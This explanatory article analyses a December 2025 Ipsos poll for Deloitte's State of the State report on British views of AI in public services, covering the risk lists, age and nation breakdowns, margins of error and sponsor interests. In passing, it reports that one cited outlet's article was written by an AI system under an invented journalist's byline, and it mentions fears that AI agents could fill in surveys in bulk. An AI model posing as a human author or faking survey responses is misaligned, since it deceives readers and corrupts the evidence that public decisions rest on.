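# The 2026 Ipsos poll on Britons' fears about AI in public services

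## What was the poll, and why was it taken?

In December 2025 the polling company Ipsos UK asked 5,847 adults across the United Kingdom what they thought of their government and of public services such as the NHS, schools, councils, the police, and the benefits and tax offices. A few questions were about artificial intelligence (AI). More people saw AI as a risk to public services than as an opportunity, and the risks people most often chose from a list were reduced human contact and job losses.

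Deloitte and Re:State commissioned the survey for *The State of the State*, their annual report on UK government. The poll supplies the half of the report that covers public opinion. Deloitte is a large professional services firm that also sells advice to public bodies. Re:State, which was called Reform until recently, is a charitable think tank that works on public service reform.

### When it happened

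Ipsos surveyed people aged 16 to 75 online from 12 to 18 December 2025. According to the press release, Deloitte's *State of the State*, Ipsos interviewed 3,813 people in England, 834 in Scotland, 685 in Wales and 515 in Northern Ireland, including extra people in the smaller nations so that each could have its own results.

The results came out ten weeks later, on Thursday 26 February 2026. Charlotte Pickles, who runs Re:State, announced them that day in the magazine Civil Service World. Pickles's *Civil service leaders share the public's frustrations over the pace of delivery* (2026) tied the findings to a parliamentary by-election in Gorton and Denton, where people were voting that day. Deloitte's release for Northern Ireland, *NHS, cost of living and immigration top list of concerns* (2026), has the same date.

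AI was a small part of Deloitte's announcement. Its national press release opened with the cost of living and covered AI only after the public's priorities and falling satisfaction with services. City AM, a London business paper, led with hospitals, reporting that Britons were complaining about them despite Labour's spending on the NHS. The technology press focused on AI, in The Register's *Brits fear AI will strip humanity from public services* and Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*. By 7 March, The Daily Perspective's *The Great AI Confidence Gap* (2026), which an AI system wrote under the byline of an invented journalist, had also used the figures.

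Anyone who read the poll in March was therefore reading opinions from the week before Christmas. Events in 2026, including a change of prime minister and a serious cyberattack on the benefits department, could not have affected the answers.

### The report it belongs to

Pickles counts the 2026 edition as the thirteenth. The design has been stable for some time. Deloitte's *The State of the State 2024* (2024) also combined a public survey with interviews with more than 100 people who run public services. For the 2026 edition, the interviewers spoke to 118 public service leaders between October 2025 and February 2026, including senior civil servants, chief constables, council chief executives, NHS leaders and elected politicians. They also spoke to some of the government's main suppliers. Deloitte's *The State of the State 2026* (2026) quotes the leaders by job title, without names.

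The survey gives percentages from a structured questionnaire put to the public, while the interviews are a separate source, from which Deloitte selected leaders' remarks. Most of the leaders were keen on AI, though some were scathing. One senior civil servant complained of "a naïve techno-utopianism in Whitehall" and said that no AI case study ever turned out as good as its press release. A council chief executive thought the council was using 5 to 10% of what AI could do, and blamed people and culture for the rest. A director at a combined authority (a body that joins up several councils) was paying £20 for a personal ChatGPT account and using it at work, over the boss's objections. Deloitte heard the same from a substantial number of interviewees and took it as a sign that the official tools did not meet their needs.

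Ipsos asked about priorities for the country, tax and spending, trust in government, local services, digital technology and climate policy, and most of the questionnaire was not about AI. It asked three main questions about AI in public services: whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk, what the biggest risks were, and what the biggest opportunities were. As one item in the question on trust, it also asked whether people trusted government to use AI responsibly.

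Pickles explained that AI is "often presented as the solution to all ills" and that Re:State wanted to know how the public and the leaders each saw its potential. Deloitte headed its summary of the results with a more practical point, that government is making progress on AI "but may need to win people over". The sponsors asked partly to advise ministers on how to gain public support.

### Where "dehumanise" comes from

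The claim that Britons fear AI will "dehumanise" public services paraphrases a heading in the report, "People don't want AI to take the humanity out of public services", which The Register sharpened a little in its headline. Respondents chose from Ipsos's list of fourteen risks, which did not include that wording. The closest options were reduced human contact, weaker human oversight, and software's inability to make judgements about people as a human would.

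Deloitte wrote the heading to sum up a pattern it saw in the most common answers, a worry about losing human judgement. This fairly describes the concern about human contact but fits the concern about job losses less well, because someone can worry about clerks losing their jobs without minding whether a person or a machine answers the phone.

### What "AI in public services" covers

The main question, as Deloitte prints it, asks about "the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in public services" and doesn't name a particular system, so respondents could have had very different software in mind.

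Many will have thought of chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language to typed questions. Councils use them, and central government has built one for its GOV.UK website. The University of Southampton's *AI could improve UK public services* (2025), which announced a study with Cambridge, listed council chatbots, GP systems and hospitals as areas where AI already had an influence.

Other tools summarise documents, draft letters or take notes for staff, and the public may never notice them. The probation service, which supervises offenders in the community, is adopting one called Justice Transcribe. Software of this type, often called an AI scribe, listens to a meeting and drafts the written record. One of Deloitte's interviewees, a senior civil servant, thought it "could revolutionise how probation handles casework". Another leader, whose department had 30 people answering correspondence,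 wondered why AI could not read the department's reports and speeches and draft the replies.

Other software scores or sorts cases so that officials know which to look at first or most closely. In *Governments are rushing to embrace AI*, Bhardwaj gives the examples of picking out likely tax cheats and helping health services screen for cancer. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used such a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Some police leaders want to go further. One told Deloitte's interviewers about plans for "virtual officers" that would listen to 999 calls so that the force could start responding sooner.

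These uses raise different worries, which a single percentage for "AI" combines. A chatbot may replace a receptionist. A scribe leaves the probation officer in the room and may give them more time to look up from the keyboard. A fraud model may check a claim without the claimant ever knowing.

### What the government was trying to do

The poll came eleven months after Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. He presented the plan as a way to make the UK a global leader in AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change's *What the UK thinks about AI*. The government promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the nation. NatCen's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a chapter from a long-running survey of British attitudes, lists better public services among the plan's main aims, along with higher productivity and shared prosperity.

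In *Solid State*, an essay for the Fabian Society, Donaghy took up that phrase and argued that the ambition could succeed only with the public and public-sector workers as partners. Donaghy cited as a warning the National Programme for IT, an NHS computer project that ran from 2002 to 2011 and failed at a cost of more than £10 billion. Donaghy thought it failed because nobody had consulted the patients and staff it would affect.

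Ministers published a second document, a blueprint for digital government, in January 2025. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later examined it at length. Its report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June, accepts the goal but criticises nearly everything else. The committee found no clear plan for achieving the vision. It listed "hype" among the barriers to success, citing the claim that digitisation would save £45 billion a year, which it thought undermined the government's credibility and demoralised civil servants. It also warned that the programme would struggle without public consent, of which the December poll is one measure.

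The government reorganised its work on AI in the summer of 2026. By 22 July Andy Burnham was prime minister, and peers were asking about the new government's decision to disband the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Two days later Burnham launched an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce is modelled on the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce and is meant to transform public services and lead the adoption of AI across the public sector. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend Cabinet.

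The autumn Budget then provided new funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, still promised faster public services, but much of the new money was for security, including £165 million for defences against biological threats and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI systems. The Chancellor, John Healey, also set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, and said he shared working people's concerns.

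By 30 November Burnham sounded more worried. He told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also records a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the DWP that he suspected AI tools had made possible. Burnham was talking about control over the most advanced systems and the companies that build them. The worries in the poll were closer to a separate question, whether a benefits officer can overrule a piece of software.

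On the same day, Liz Kendall, a former technology secretary and member of the governing party, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that AI had not so far been a top priority for government. She wants AI to feature throughout the government's coming 10-year plan and its next Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets.

### The mood in which people answered

Respondents were judging a new technology in services that many of them already thought were getting worse. Ipsos asked how satisfied people were with various services in their local area, which it had last asked for *The State of the State* in 2020.

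| Local service | Satisfied, 2020 | Satisfied, 2025 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and healthcare | 65% | 31% | −34 |
| Schools | 49% | 33% | −16 |
| Safety from crime | 51% | 35% | −16 |
| Council services | 61% | 47% | −14 |
| Social care | 34% | 20% | −14 |
| Public transport | 51% | 42% | −9 |

Satisfaction with hospitals and healthcare fell by more than half. Satisfaction with social care, which was already low, fell by two-fifths. Rachel Charlton, the Deloitte partner responsible for the report, said in the press release that local services had "done incredibly well to maintain public satisfaction since the pandemic". That is a generous description of these figures, but she also admitted that satisfaction was down overall. Pickles wrote that satisfaction was "plummeting".

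The net scores (the percentage satisfied minus the percentage dissatisfied) are a little less bleak. Council services scored +18, schools +12, hospitals and healthcare −11, and social care −18. Hospitals scored far worse in Northern Ireland, at −38, with 58% of people there dissatisfied, up from 18% in 2020.

The 2020 figure may be higher than a normal year's would have been, because the pandemic began that year and many people felt unusually warm towards the NHS. Two readings five years apart also cannot show when the fall happened or whether it has stopped. Deloitte attributes the hospital figure to waiting lists, which the pandemic lengthened. It adds that the lists had recently been getting shorter and that opinion might take a while to catch up.

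Over half of people (54%) thought the NHS would get worse in the next few years, and fewer than 15% thought it would get better. People also put delivering major projects on time and to budget at or near the bottom of the things they trusted government to do, which is relevant here because a national AI programme is a major project.

Respondents were not convinced that earlier technology had improved public services either. When asked about booking appointments, 32% said the growing use of digital tools had made it easier and 30% said it had made it harder. On having to repeat themselves to different officials, 20% said digital tools had improved things and 32% said they had made things worse. When asked about the final outcome they got from public services, 42% said digital technology had made no difference, which was the most common answer.

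## What did people answer, and who was most worried?

Ipsos asked three main questions about AI, a general one followed by two with lists to choose from. The general question was whether people, on balance, considered AI "more of an opportunity or a risk for improving" service delivery. Thirty-seven per cent saw more of a risk and 23% more of an opportunity, a net score of −14. Another 25% thought AI was equally an opportunity and a risk, 13% did not know, and only 2% expected it to have little impact either way.

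Risk was the most common single answer, but not a majority one, and more respondents (40%) took neither side. Someone who wanted the public to sound keener could combine the 25% who saw risk and opportunity as equal with the 23% who saw more opportunity, and report that nearly half saw at least as much opportunity as risk. Counted the same way, 62% saw at least as much risk as opportunity.

Deloitte merges the answers "much more" and "more" into one figure, so its chart doesn't separate people who were seriously alarmed from those who leaned slightly towards caution. The question is also worded a little oddly, because AI can be a risk to services, but it is hard to see how it could be a risk "for improving" them. The question was about delivery, so someone who expected AI to speed up the tax office and put its clerks out of work had to decide whether the lost jobs counted.

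### Age

| Age | More of an opportunity | Both equally | More of a risk | Little impact | Don't know | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 34 | 31% | 23% | 34% | 2% | 10% | −3 |
| 35 to 54 | 23% | 24% | 38% | 2% | 13% | −15 |
| 55 to 75 | 14% | 27% | 40% | 3% | 16% | −26 |
| All | 23% | 25% | 37% | 2% | 13% | −14 |

People over 55 were the most worried. Nearly three times as many of them saw a risk as saw an opportunity, while among under-35s the two numbers were almost equal. Pickles points out that more people saw risk than opportunity in every age group. The printed figures support this, but the gap among the youngest is small enough that it could be due to chance.

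The share of people who saw AI as an opportunity was 17 percentage points lower in the oldest group than in the youngest, while the share who saw it as a risk was only 6 points higher. Deloitte describes this pattern as concern that increases with age, but the drop in perceived opportunity accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in net scores. Older people were also more likely to say that they did not know.

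The published results don't explain why. Older people use the NHS more and may feel they have more to lose if it gets worse, or they may have used AI less. Deloitte also doesn't break down the two lists by age, so it is unclear whether pensioners worry more about human contact and younger workers more about jobs.

### Women, men and the four nations

Women were more likely than men to see AI as a risk, according to Deloitte, which gives no figures for either group. Data from Britain's official statistics office, the ONS (2025), give some idea of how large the gap might be. In August 2025, 59% of men and 49% of women said they would trust at least one public service to use AI for some of its tasks. The ONS asked about trust in particular services and left out Northern Ireland, so the Ipsos gap could easily be wider or narrower than ten points.

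Northern Ireland was the most positive part of the UK, but only slightly. The Northern Ireland Chamber, a business group that published the local results, reports that 26% of people there saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, three points above the UK figure. About 34% of respondents there thought AI could help process information and 33% thought it could reduce administration, both within a point of the UK result. Slightly more people there than across the UK thought it could speed up delivery and shorten waits (29% against 26%). This would fit a place where most people were dissatisfied with their hospitals, though a three-point difference is weak evidence.

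Worries in Northern Ireland were close to the national ones too. The Chamber gives a single figure of 49% for concern about job losses and reduced human contact, presumably because the same share of people worried about each. Deloitte's chapter on Northern Ireland has a heading that could mislead, "AI seen as an opportunity rather than risk". It describes the views of the officials and politicians Deloitte interviewed, while only about a quarter of the public there took that view.

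In Scotland, 56% of people named reduced human contact as a risk, five points more than in the UK as a whole. The Edinburgh Chamber also reports that 52% named job losses and 48% named loss of oversight, both barely above the UK figures. Scots were no less hopeful about the benefits: 33% chose less administration, 33% analysing more information, and 28% lower costs. Deloitte's report has no AI percentages for Wales.

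### The fourteen risks

Ipsos also gave respondents a list of possible dangers and asked which ones they considered "the biggest risks associated with using AI in public services". Respondents could choose several. The options appear here slightly shortened, sorted by subject in the right-hand column.

| Risk | Chosen by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced human contact | 51% | Contact and judgement |
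| Job losses due to automation | 50% | Jobs |
| Over-reliance on technology, reducing human oversight | 47% | Contact and judgement |
| Privacy and data security | 46% | Data |
| Inability to judge people's cases as a human would | 36% | Contact and judgement |
| More errors | 36% | Errors and fairness |
| Lack of transparency or accountability in decisions | 34% | Errors and fairness |
| Difficulty for people less confident with technology | 34% | Errors and fairness |
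| Ethical concerns and bias, including discrimination | 34% | Errors and fairness |
| Cost to the taxpayer of new software and IT | 31% | Cost and delivery |
| Distraction from more important priorities | 28% | Cost and delivery |
| Staff without the skills to make the most of AI | 26% | Cost and delivery |
| Reduced quality of services | 26% | Cost and delivery |
| Slower service because of technical issues | 18% | Cost and delivery |

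Respondents chose four options much more often than the rest. Privacy, the lowest of the four, was ten percentage points ahead of the next option. Two of the four are about human involvement, one is about jobs and one is about data. Practical problems that have caused past government computer projects to fail, such as cost and poorly prepared staff, came near the bottom.

The three options on contact and judgement describe different concerns. A patient who can't get past a chatbot to reach a receptionist has lost human contact. A benefits officer who approves whatever the software recommends is not overseeing it, even if the claimant is sitting across the desk. Deloitte's press release shortens this second option to "loss of human oversight", omitting the cause given in the questionnaire, over-reliance on the technology. The third concern is that software can't weigh up a person's circumstances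 as a human can, and closer supervision would not fix that limitation.

These figures don't show how many people had at least one of the three worries. The share must be at least 51%, the figure for the most common worry, and it could be almost everyone, because the three percentages add up to 134.

The jobs option did not specify whose jobs. Some of the 50% who chose it may have been thinking of nurses and council staff, and others of unemployment in general.

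Computing reported that most Britons feared AI could erode human contact and oversight. A narrow majority (51%) did choose reduced human contact, but fewer than half chose reduced oversight. "Feared" is also too strong, because people were asked to name AI's biggest risk, and someone broadly in favour of AI can still do that. Only 37% thought AI was more of a risk than an opportunity, so at least 14% of all respondents chose reduced contact without thinking that the risks outweighed the opportunities. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 37% will have picked other risks instead.

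Bias and digital exclusion each worried 34% of people, slightly more than chose any of the benefits listed, while 26% worried about service quality. Pickles finds it encouraging for government that people were "much less concerned" about digital exclusion, ethics or service quality than about keeping the human element. She is right about quality, but the other two figures offer little reassurance. Deloitte remarks that ethical concerns, which people in the public sector often debate, came relatively low on the public's list. However, only the option about bias used the word "ethical". Privacy, accountability and human oversight are also ethical matters, and two of those three finished in the top four.

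### The thirteen opportunities

The question about benefits had the same form, with "opportunities" in place of "risks".

| Opportunity | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Ability to handle more information, such as analysing trends | 33% |
| Less paperwork for staff, giving them more time for other work | 33% |
| Reduced costs, for example through efficiencies or needing fewer staff | 26% |
| Faster delivery and reduced waiting times | 26% |
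| Less human error | 24% |
| Quicker and more accurate responses, for example from chatbots | 21% |
| Easier access to services and information | 21% |
| Less human bias or discrimination | 19% |
| More consistent and logical decisions | 15% |
| Improved quality of services | 15% |
| More innovation in the public sector | 14% |
| Greater accuracy and better decision-making | 14% |
| More skilled technology jobs in the public sector | 13% |

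No more than a third of respondents chose any one benefit. The two most popular were in the analysis and paperwork behind a service, which the public mostly doesn't see. Fewer people chose benefits they would notice themselves, such as a shorter wait or a quicker reply. Only 15% chose better services, the government's stated reason for adopting AI.

Deloitte detects "a strong sense" that the public want AI to free staff from administration so that they can spend more time with people or on other human tasks. Rachel Charlton, the Deloitte partner, made the same point in the press release, saying the public needed reassurance that AI would "free up time for frontline workers". The option that a third of respondents chose was more time for staff to do "other work", which could be anything. Deloitte may well be right about what people want, but none of the thirteen options offered more time with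 a nurse or a social worker, so the poll could not measure how many people wanted that.

Pickles interprets the results to mean that people would accept AI that speeds up back-office work and supports frontline staff, provided they could still speak to a person when they needed to and trusted that humans were overseeing the system. This is a reasonable guess, since human contact and oversight rank high on one list and paperwork ranks high on the other, but Ipsos did not ask whether those safeguards would change anyone's mind.

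### Five risks for every three benefits

Respondents could choose several answers, and on average they chose about 5.0 of the fourteen risks and about 2.7 of the thirteen opportunities. These averages come from adding up the percentages in each list (497 and 274) and dividing by 100. The extra option on the risk list explains very little of the difference, because an average of 36% of respondents chose each risk and 21% chose each opportunity. The most popular opportunities, at 33%, would have come tenth among the risks.

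The count measures how many kinds of trouble people expected, but it does not measure how much each one mattered to them. Someone who hoped for one large benefit, such as a much shorter hospital waiting list, and foresaw five minor annoyances would have ticked more risks than benefits but could still have been in favour of AI in public services.

Several items on the two lists are near opposites, which allows a closer comparison.

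| Subject | Chose the risk | Chose the benefit | Benefit minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: slower or faster service | 18% | 26% | +8 |
| Cost: new systems or savings | 31% | 26% | −5 |
| Quality: reduced or improved | 26% | 15% | −11 |
| Errors: more, or less human error | 36% | 24% | −12 |
| Access: harder or easier | 34% | 21% | −13 |
| Bias: in the software, or less human bias | 34% | 19% | −15 |
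| Judgement: less human, or more consistent and logical | 36% | 15% | −21 |
| Jobs: losses, or more skilled technology posts | 50% | 13% | −37 |

Optimists outnumbered pessimists only on the question of speed. People were more likely to think AI would make public services faster than to think it would make them fairer or better.

A person could sensibly choose both answers in some of these seemingly contradictory pairs. A new system can cost a lot to build and save money later. Software can catch mistakes that clerks make while making others that no clerk would. On bias, an algorithm may apply the same rule to everyone, but that rule may be unfair to some people. Deloitte doesn't report how many people chose both answers in a pair.

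Job cuts could count as either a risk or a benefit in the poll. Half of respondents named job losses as a risk, and a quarter chose an opportunity that gave "needing fewer staff" as an example of how to save money.

The risk people chose most often had no matching benefit on the list. The benefits included neither more human contact nor better protection of personal data. Adding these might have raised the total for opportunities a little, but their absence could hardly account for a gap of more than two choices per person.

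### Trust in government to use AI responsibly

The trust question covered the UK government and the three devolved governments, and one of its nine items was using AI responsibly. Deloitte charts the results as net trust, on a scale from −60 to 20. It doesn't label the individual points with values, so there is no exact score on responsible AI use for any of the four governments.

Deloitte's commentary lists using up-to-date technology, taking environmentally responsible decisions and working well with others as government's relative strengths, and delivering outcomes and major projects as the things people trusted it least to do. AI is in neither group, so its score was presumably somewhere in the middle. *Government must do more than lean on AI to restore public trust* (2026), an article on the business news site Consultancy.uk, reports net trust of −50 in the UK government to deliver the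 outcomes people want, down from −40 a year earlier. The score for AI was probably better than that, but Deloitte still describes trust on AI as low.

Deloitte suggests that this low trust may be why more people saw AI as a risk than as an opportunity. It refers to trust in the public sector to use AI "effectively", but the question was about using it "responsibly". A person could trust ministers to respect privacy but not to manage the software well, or the reverse. Testing the idea would require comparing the trust answers of people who saw a risk with those of people who saw an opportunity, which Deloitte's report does not do.

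The closest available figure comes from a different poll. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reported that 40% of UK adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. The polling company Opinium surveyed more than 2,000 people for the innovation charity Nesta, and the results came out on 11 December, the day before Ipsos began its survey. Opinium's question covered the whole public sector, including hospitals and schools, which many people trust more than they trust politicians, so a figure for the UK government alone could well be lower.

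## How far can the figures be trusted?

The main result, that more people saw AI in public services as a risk than as an opportunity, would still hold after almost any reasonable allowance for error. Some of the finer points that the sponsors and the press drew from the poll are less well supported, either because the numbers are too close together or because Ipsos never asked the question that would settle the matter.

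### How Ipsos found its respondents

Online pollsters keep panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for points or small payments. Ipsos (2022) told buyers of its online surveys that its respondents came from its own iSay panels, some local panels and outside partners. Deloitte doesn't say which of these supplied the December poll.

Ipsos recruits from the panel using quotas, which are targets for how many people it needs from each part of the population. It invites members, accepts those who fit and closes each quota once it is full, so a 30-year-old Londoner who opens the invitation late may be turned away because Ipsos already has enough young Londoners. Deloitte says the quotas matched the "UK adult offline population", which presumably means all adults, not only internet users. Deloitte doesn't list the traits Ipsos used, though age, sex and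 region are usual.

Weighting then corrects any remaining mismatch by counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one. The correction can be large. In Ipsos' *Disunited Kingdom* (2025), a poll of 2,451 UK adults in the same age range conducted a few weeks earlier, 59% of respondents were graduates, and weighting reduced their share to 35%.

For a random sample, researchers instead start with a list that covers nearly everyone, such as the Royal Mail's file of addresses. They pick from it at random and then keep trying to reach the people they picked, so nobody can volunteer. Because they know each person's chance of selection, they can calculate how much the result is likely to differ from the true figure.

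With a quota sample, pollsters don't know each person's chance of being selected. They have to assume that panel members think like other people of the same age, sex and region, which may be wrong, particularly about technology. A 70-year-old in Leeds who fills in online surveys for points is probably more at ease with computers than many neighbours of the same age, and weighting by age and region can't correct for that.

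Random samples have a problem too, because most people picked for them don't reply. NatCen (2026) expected a return rate of only 19% when it planned the extra interviews in Wales and Northern Ireland for the 2025 British Social Attitudes survey. The people who do reply have also chosen to take part, although they were first picked at random.

### Who is missing

The December poll left out everyone over 75. They are among the heaviest users of hospitals, GPs and social care, and the most likely to struggle if a surgery replaces its receptionist with a chatbot.

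Ipsos introduced the upper age limit when it moved the survey online. For *The State of the State in 2019* (2019), it interviewed 1,360 people aged 15 or over face to face, with no upper limit. Ipsos still works this way when a client needs it to, as it did for all the interviews in Ofcom's *Technology Tracker 2026* (2026), which measures how people use phones and the internet. Doorstep interviews cost far more than online ones, and would have been expensive for the 2026 poll's sample of nearly 6,000.

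People who are not online could not take part either. The communications regulator Ofcom found that 6% of UK adults have no internet at home (ISPreview, *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have*, 2026). Two-thirds of them are 75 or over, so the age limit had already excluded most of them. The remaining third is about 2% of all adults. A larger number have a connection but would never join a survey panel, because they have poor eyesight, little English or no interest in filling in forms.

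These gaps probably make the public look a little keener on AI than it is, since the oldest respondents were the most wary and the people missing are older still. The effect on the headline figure is likely to be small, though. People over 75 make up roughly a tenth of UK adults. If they felt as the 55-to-75s did, with a net score of −26, including them would move the overall score from −14 to about −15. However, the poll contains no information about what the very old want from services.

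### The margin of error

If Ipsos had drawn its 5,847 respondents at random, the margin of error for the 51% who chose reduced human contact would be about ±1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula multiplies 1.96 by the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share who gave a given answer and n is the number of respondents. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 5,847), or 0.0128.

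Ipsos interviewed far more people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland than their populations called for, then gave their answers less weight in the UK results. This makes the true margin of error for the UK slightly larger. The population shares below come from the weighted totals in *Disunited Kingdom*.

| Nation | Respondents | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight per respondent |
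|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 3,813 | 65% | 84% | 1.29 |
| Scotland | 834 | 14% | 8% | 0.58 |
| Wales | 685 | 12% | 5% | 0.40 |
| Northern Ireland | 515 | 9% | 3% | 0.32 |

Each respondent in England counts about four times as much towards the UK result as each respondent in Northern Ireland. England makes up 84% of the UK result but only 65% of the interviews, so some of the interviews elsewhere add little to the precision of the UK figure. Squaring each nation's population share, dividing by its number of respondents and adding the four results gives about 0.000199, and 1 divided by that is roughly 5,000. The poll is therefore about as precise as a random sample of 5,000 people, which has a margin of error of ±1.4 points.

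Weighting for other traits widens the margin of error further. If Ipsos had to weight for graduates as heavily in December as in the earlier poll, the margin would be about ±1.5 percentage points.

The margin of error on a gap between two answers is wider than the margin on either answer. The table applies the same method, with the boosts but no other weighting, to some comparisons people have drawn from the poll.

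| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| More of a risk or an opportunity, everyone (37% and 23%) | 14 | ±2.1 |
| More of a risk or an opportunity, ages 16 to 34 (34% and 31%) | 3 | ±3.9 |
| Reduced human contact or job losses (51% and 50%) | 1 | about ±2 |
| Reduced human contact, Scotland and the UK (56% and 51%) | 5 | ±3.4 |
| More of an opportunity, Northern Ireland and the UK (26% and 23%) | 3 | ±3.9 |

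The overall gap of 14 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap among under-35s could be. Deloitte gives only the total number of respondents, so the number of under-35s has to be estimated from another source. They made up 32% of the weighted sample in *Disunited Kingdom*, and the same share of the December poll would be about 1,900 people. If under-35s were evenly divided, a sample of that size would still show a gap of three points or more about one time in seven. It is safer to say that opinion among under-35s was split.

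Loss of the human touch, which headlines gave as the public's top fear, led job losses by only one point, and a different sample could have reversed the order. It isn't certain that a majority of the public share this fear, because the margin of error around 51% runs from just under 50% to just over 52%. Scotland's greater concern about human contact is probably real, but Northern Ireland's greater optimism may be due to chance, although Deloitte's map of the UK labels it the part "most positive about AI".

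All these margins cover chance alone, and polls go wrong in other ways. Elections give some idea of the total error, because pollsters can compare their estimates with the result. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* includes a standard warning, based on recent general elections, that a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of lying within 4 points of a poll's estimate. Polls on AI in public services can't be checked this way, but it seems sensible to allow for errors of a similar size. If the share who saw a risk was 4 points too high and the share who saw an opportunity 4 points too low, risk would still lead by 33% to 27%.

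Ipsos belongs to the council, whose members must post full tables within two working days of publication or supply them on request. The tables should give the questions in the order respondents saw them and the size of every subgroup before and after weighting. Deloitte's methodology note doesn't say where to find the tables.

### What the lists could measure

Half the respondents chose "reduced human contact" when Ipsos showed them a list of risks and asked which were the biggest. Some may worry about it a great deal, while others may never have thought about it until they saw the list. People shown a list often choose worries they would not have raised themselves, and the percentages are much higher than when people answer in their own words.

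The AI questions did not measure how strongly people felt, so someone mildly irritated by chatbots and someone terrified of them would have ticked the same box. Ipsos did use a scale in *Disunited Kingdom*, asking people how concerned or unconcerned they were about the economy, extremism and several other subjects.

Respondents ticked five of the fourteen risks on average, so the word "biggest" did little to limit their answers. Ipsos can't have set a limit of three choices, as some pollsters do. A limit of five is hard to believe, because nearly everyone would have had to tick all five. There was probably no limit, or a high one.

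Someone who ticked five of the fourteen boxes at random would have a 36% chance of ticking any particular one. Reduced human contact, at 51%, is well above that level, and slower service, at 18%, is well below it. Five other concerns (errors, bias, accountability, digital exclusion and AI's inability to judge people as a human would) each scored between 34% and 36%, which is about what respondents with no strong views would have produced.

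Several other details matter, and Deloitte doesn't print them:

- People tend to favour options near the top of a list on a screen, so pollsters usually shuffle the order for each respondent. Deloitte's charts sort the options by popularity and give no sign of the original order.
- Charts for other questions in the same report show how many people answered "none of these" or "don't know". The charts for the two AI lists show neither. If Ipsos didn't offer them, the 13% who had no view on AI in general had to tick something anyway.
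- Many of the other questions contain the words "if any", as in "which of the following issues, if any". The AI lists leave them out, which suggests to respondents that there must be some risks. The question on opportunities has the same fault, so it doesn't favour either side.
- Deloitte prints the risks before the opportunities. If respondents saw them in that order, some will have been tired by the second list and ticked fewer boxes. That could account for part of the difference between five risks and fewer than three opportunities per person.
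- There is no definition of AI.

Deloitte's claim that the public wants AI to free staff for "fundamentally human tasks" rests on a survey option that mentioned only "other work". The claim would be stronger if the people who ticked that option also worried about losing human contact, but Deloitte doesn't report the overlap. With 33% choosing the first and 51% the second, the overlap could be anything from zero to a third of the sample. A better test would ask people to choose between uses for the time that AI saves, such as longer appointments, shorter queues or a smaller wage bill. A quarter of respondents ticked lower costs, an option that mentioned "needing fewer staff", so the public may not want all the savings to go into human contact.

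### The sponsors' interests

Deloitte earns money from government technology projects. Rachel Charlton, the partner responsible for the report, has spent more than 20 years on what her Deloitte profile calls "technology-enabled transformation", and the profile describes her as passionate about what AI can do for government. Re:State has a less obvious financial interest, but it exists to promote public service reform.

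There is little reason to think that Deloitte's wish to see more AI in government biased the figures. Ipsos did the fieldwork, the main question offered risk and opportunity on equal terms, and the answer was unwelcome to Deloitte. Deloitte also published the percentages for all fourteen risks, when it could have published only the top three.

The sponsors' outlook is clearer in how they interpreted the results. Deloitte concludes that government should engage the public on how and why it will use AI "to ease their concerns". This treats the concerns as an obstacle to adoption, whereas a trade union could have used the same numbers to argue that ministers should slow down. The claim about freeing up staff is also convenient for the sponsors, since it turns the worry that AI will replace people into a reason to buy it.

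Sponsors also choose which results to publish, and Deloitte left out the figures for men and women and nearly everything on AI in Wales. The polling council's rules offer some protection, because when a client publishes part of a private poll, the pollster must also release any other findings that cast doubt on the published ones.

### Careless, false and artificial respondents

Panels pay people to answer, so some join for the money and answer carelessly. A few invent an age or a background to qualify for more surveys. Since 2025 researchers have also worried that AI agents, programs that can operate a web browser by themselves, could fill in questionnaires in bulk.

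The best-known British failure came to light the month after Deloitte published the poll. In 2024 YouGov, a rival of Ipsos, had surveyed churchgoing for the Bible Society and found that 12% of people attended at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with a marked rise among the young. The charity announced a "Quiet Revival". After long outside scrutiny, YouGov re-examined its data and found that fraudulent respondents had shifted the result by a few points. It had not properly applied some of its own anti-fraud checks, and it apologised. NatCen's *No revival in sight* later reported that church attendance in Britain was still below its pre-pandemic level.

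The Bible Society blamed YouGov. But David Voas, an emeritus professor at University College London who studies religion, told an online briefing that experts had been warning the charity about "bogus respondents" for most of a year (Religion News Service, 2026).

YouGov explained that fraudsters tend to pose as members of groups that pollsters find hard to recruit, because those groups receive more invitations. The church survey was especially vulnerable because it had strict quotas for young people by ethnicity. Such fraud could also have affected parts of the December poll, most obviously the near-even split among the under-35s and the boosted samples in Wales and Northern Ireland, where Ipsos needed more people than usual from small populations.

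The headline gap is much more reliable. A few points of error can turn 8% into 12%, which is enough to suggest a religious revival, but too little to produce a 14-point lead. If the public had been evenly divided, at least 14% of the sample would have to be false respondents who all answered "risk". People who click at random would narrow the gap, since they choose each side equally often.

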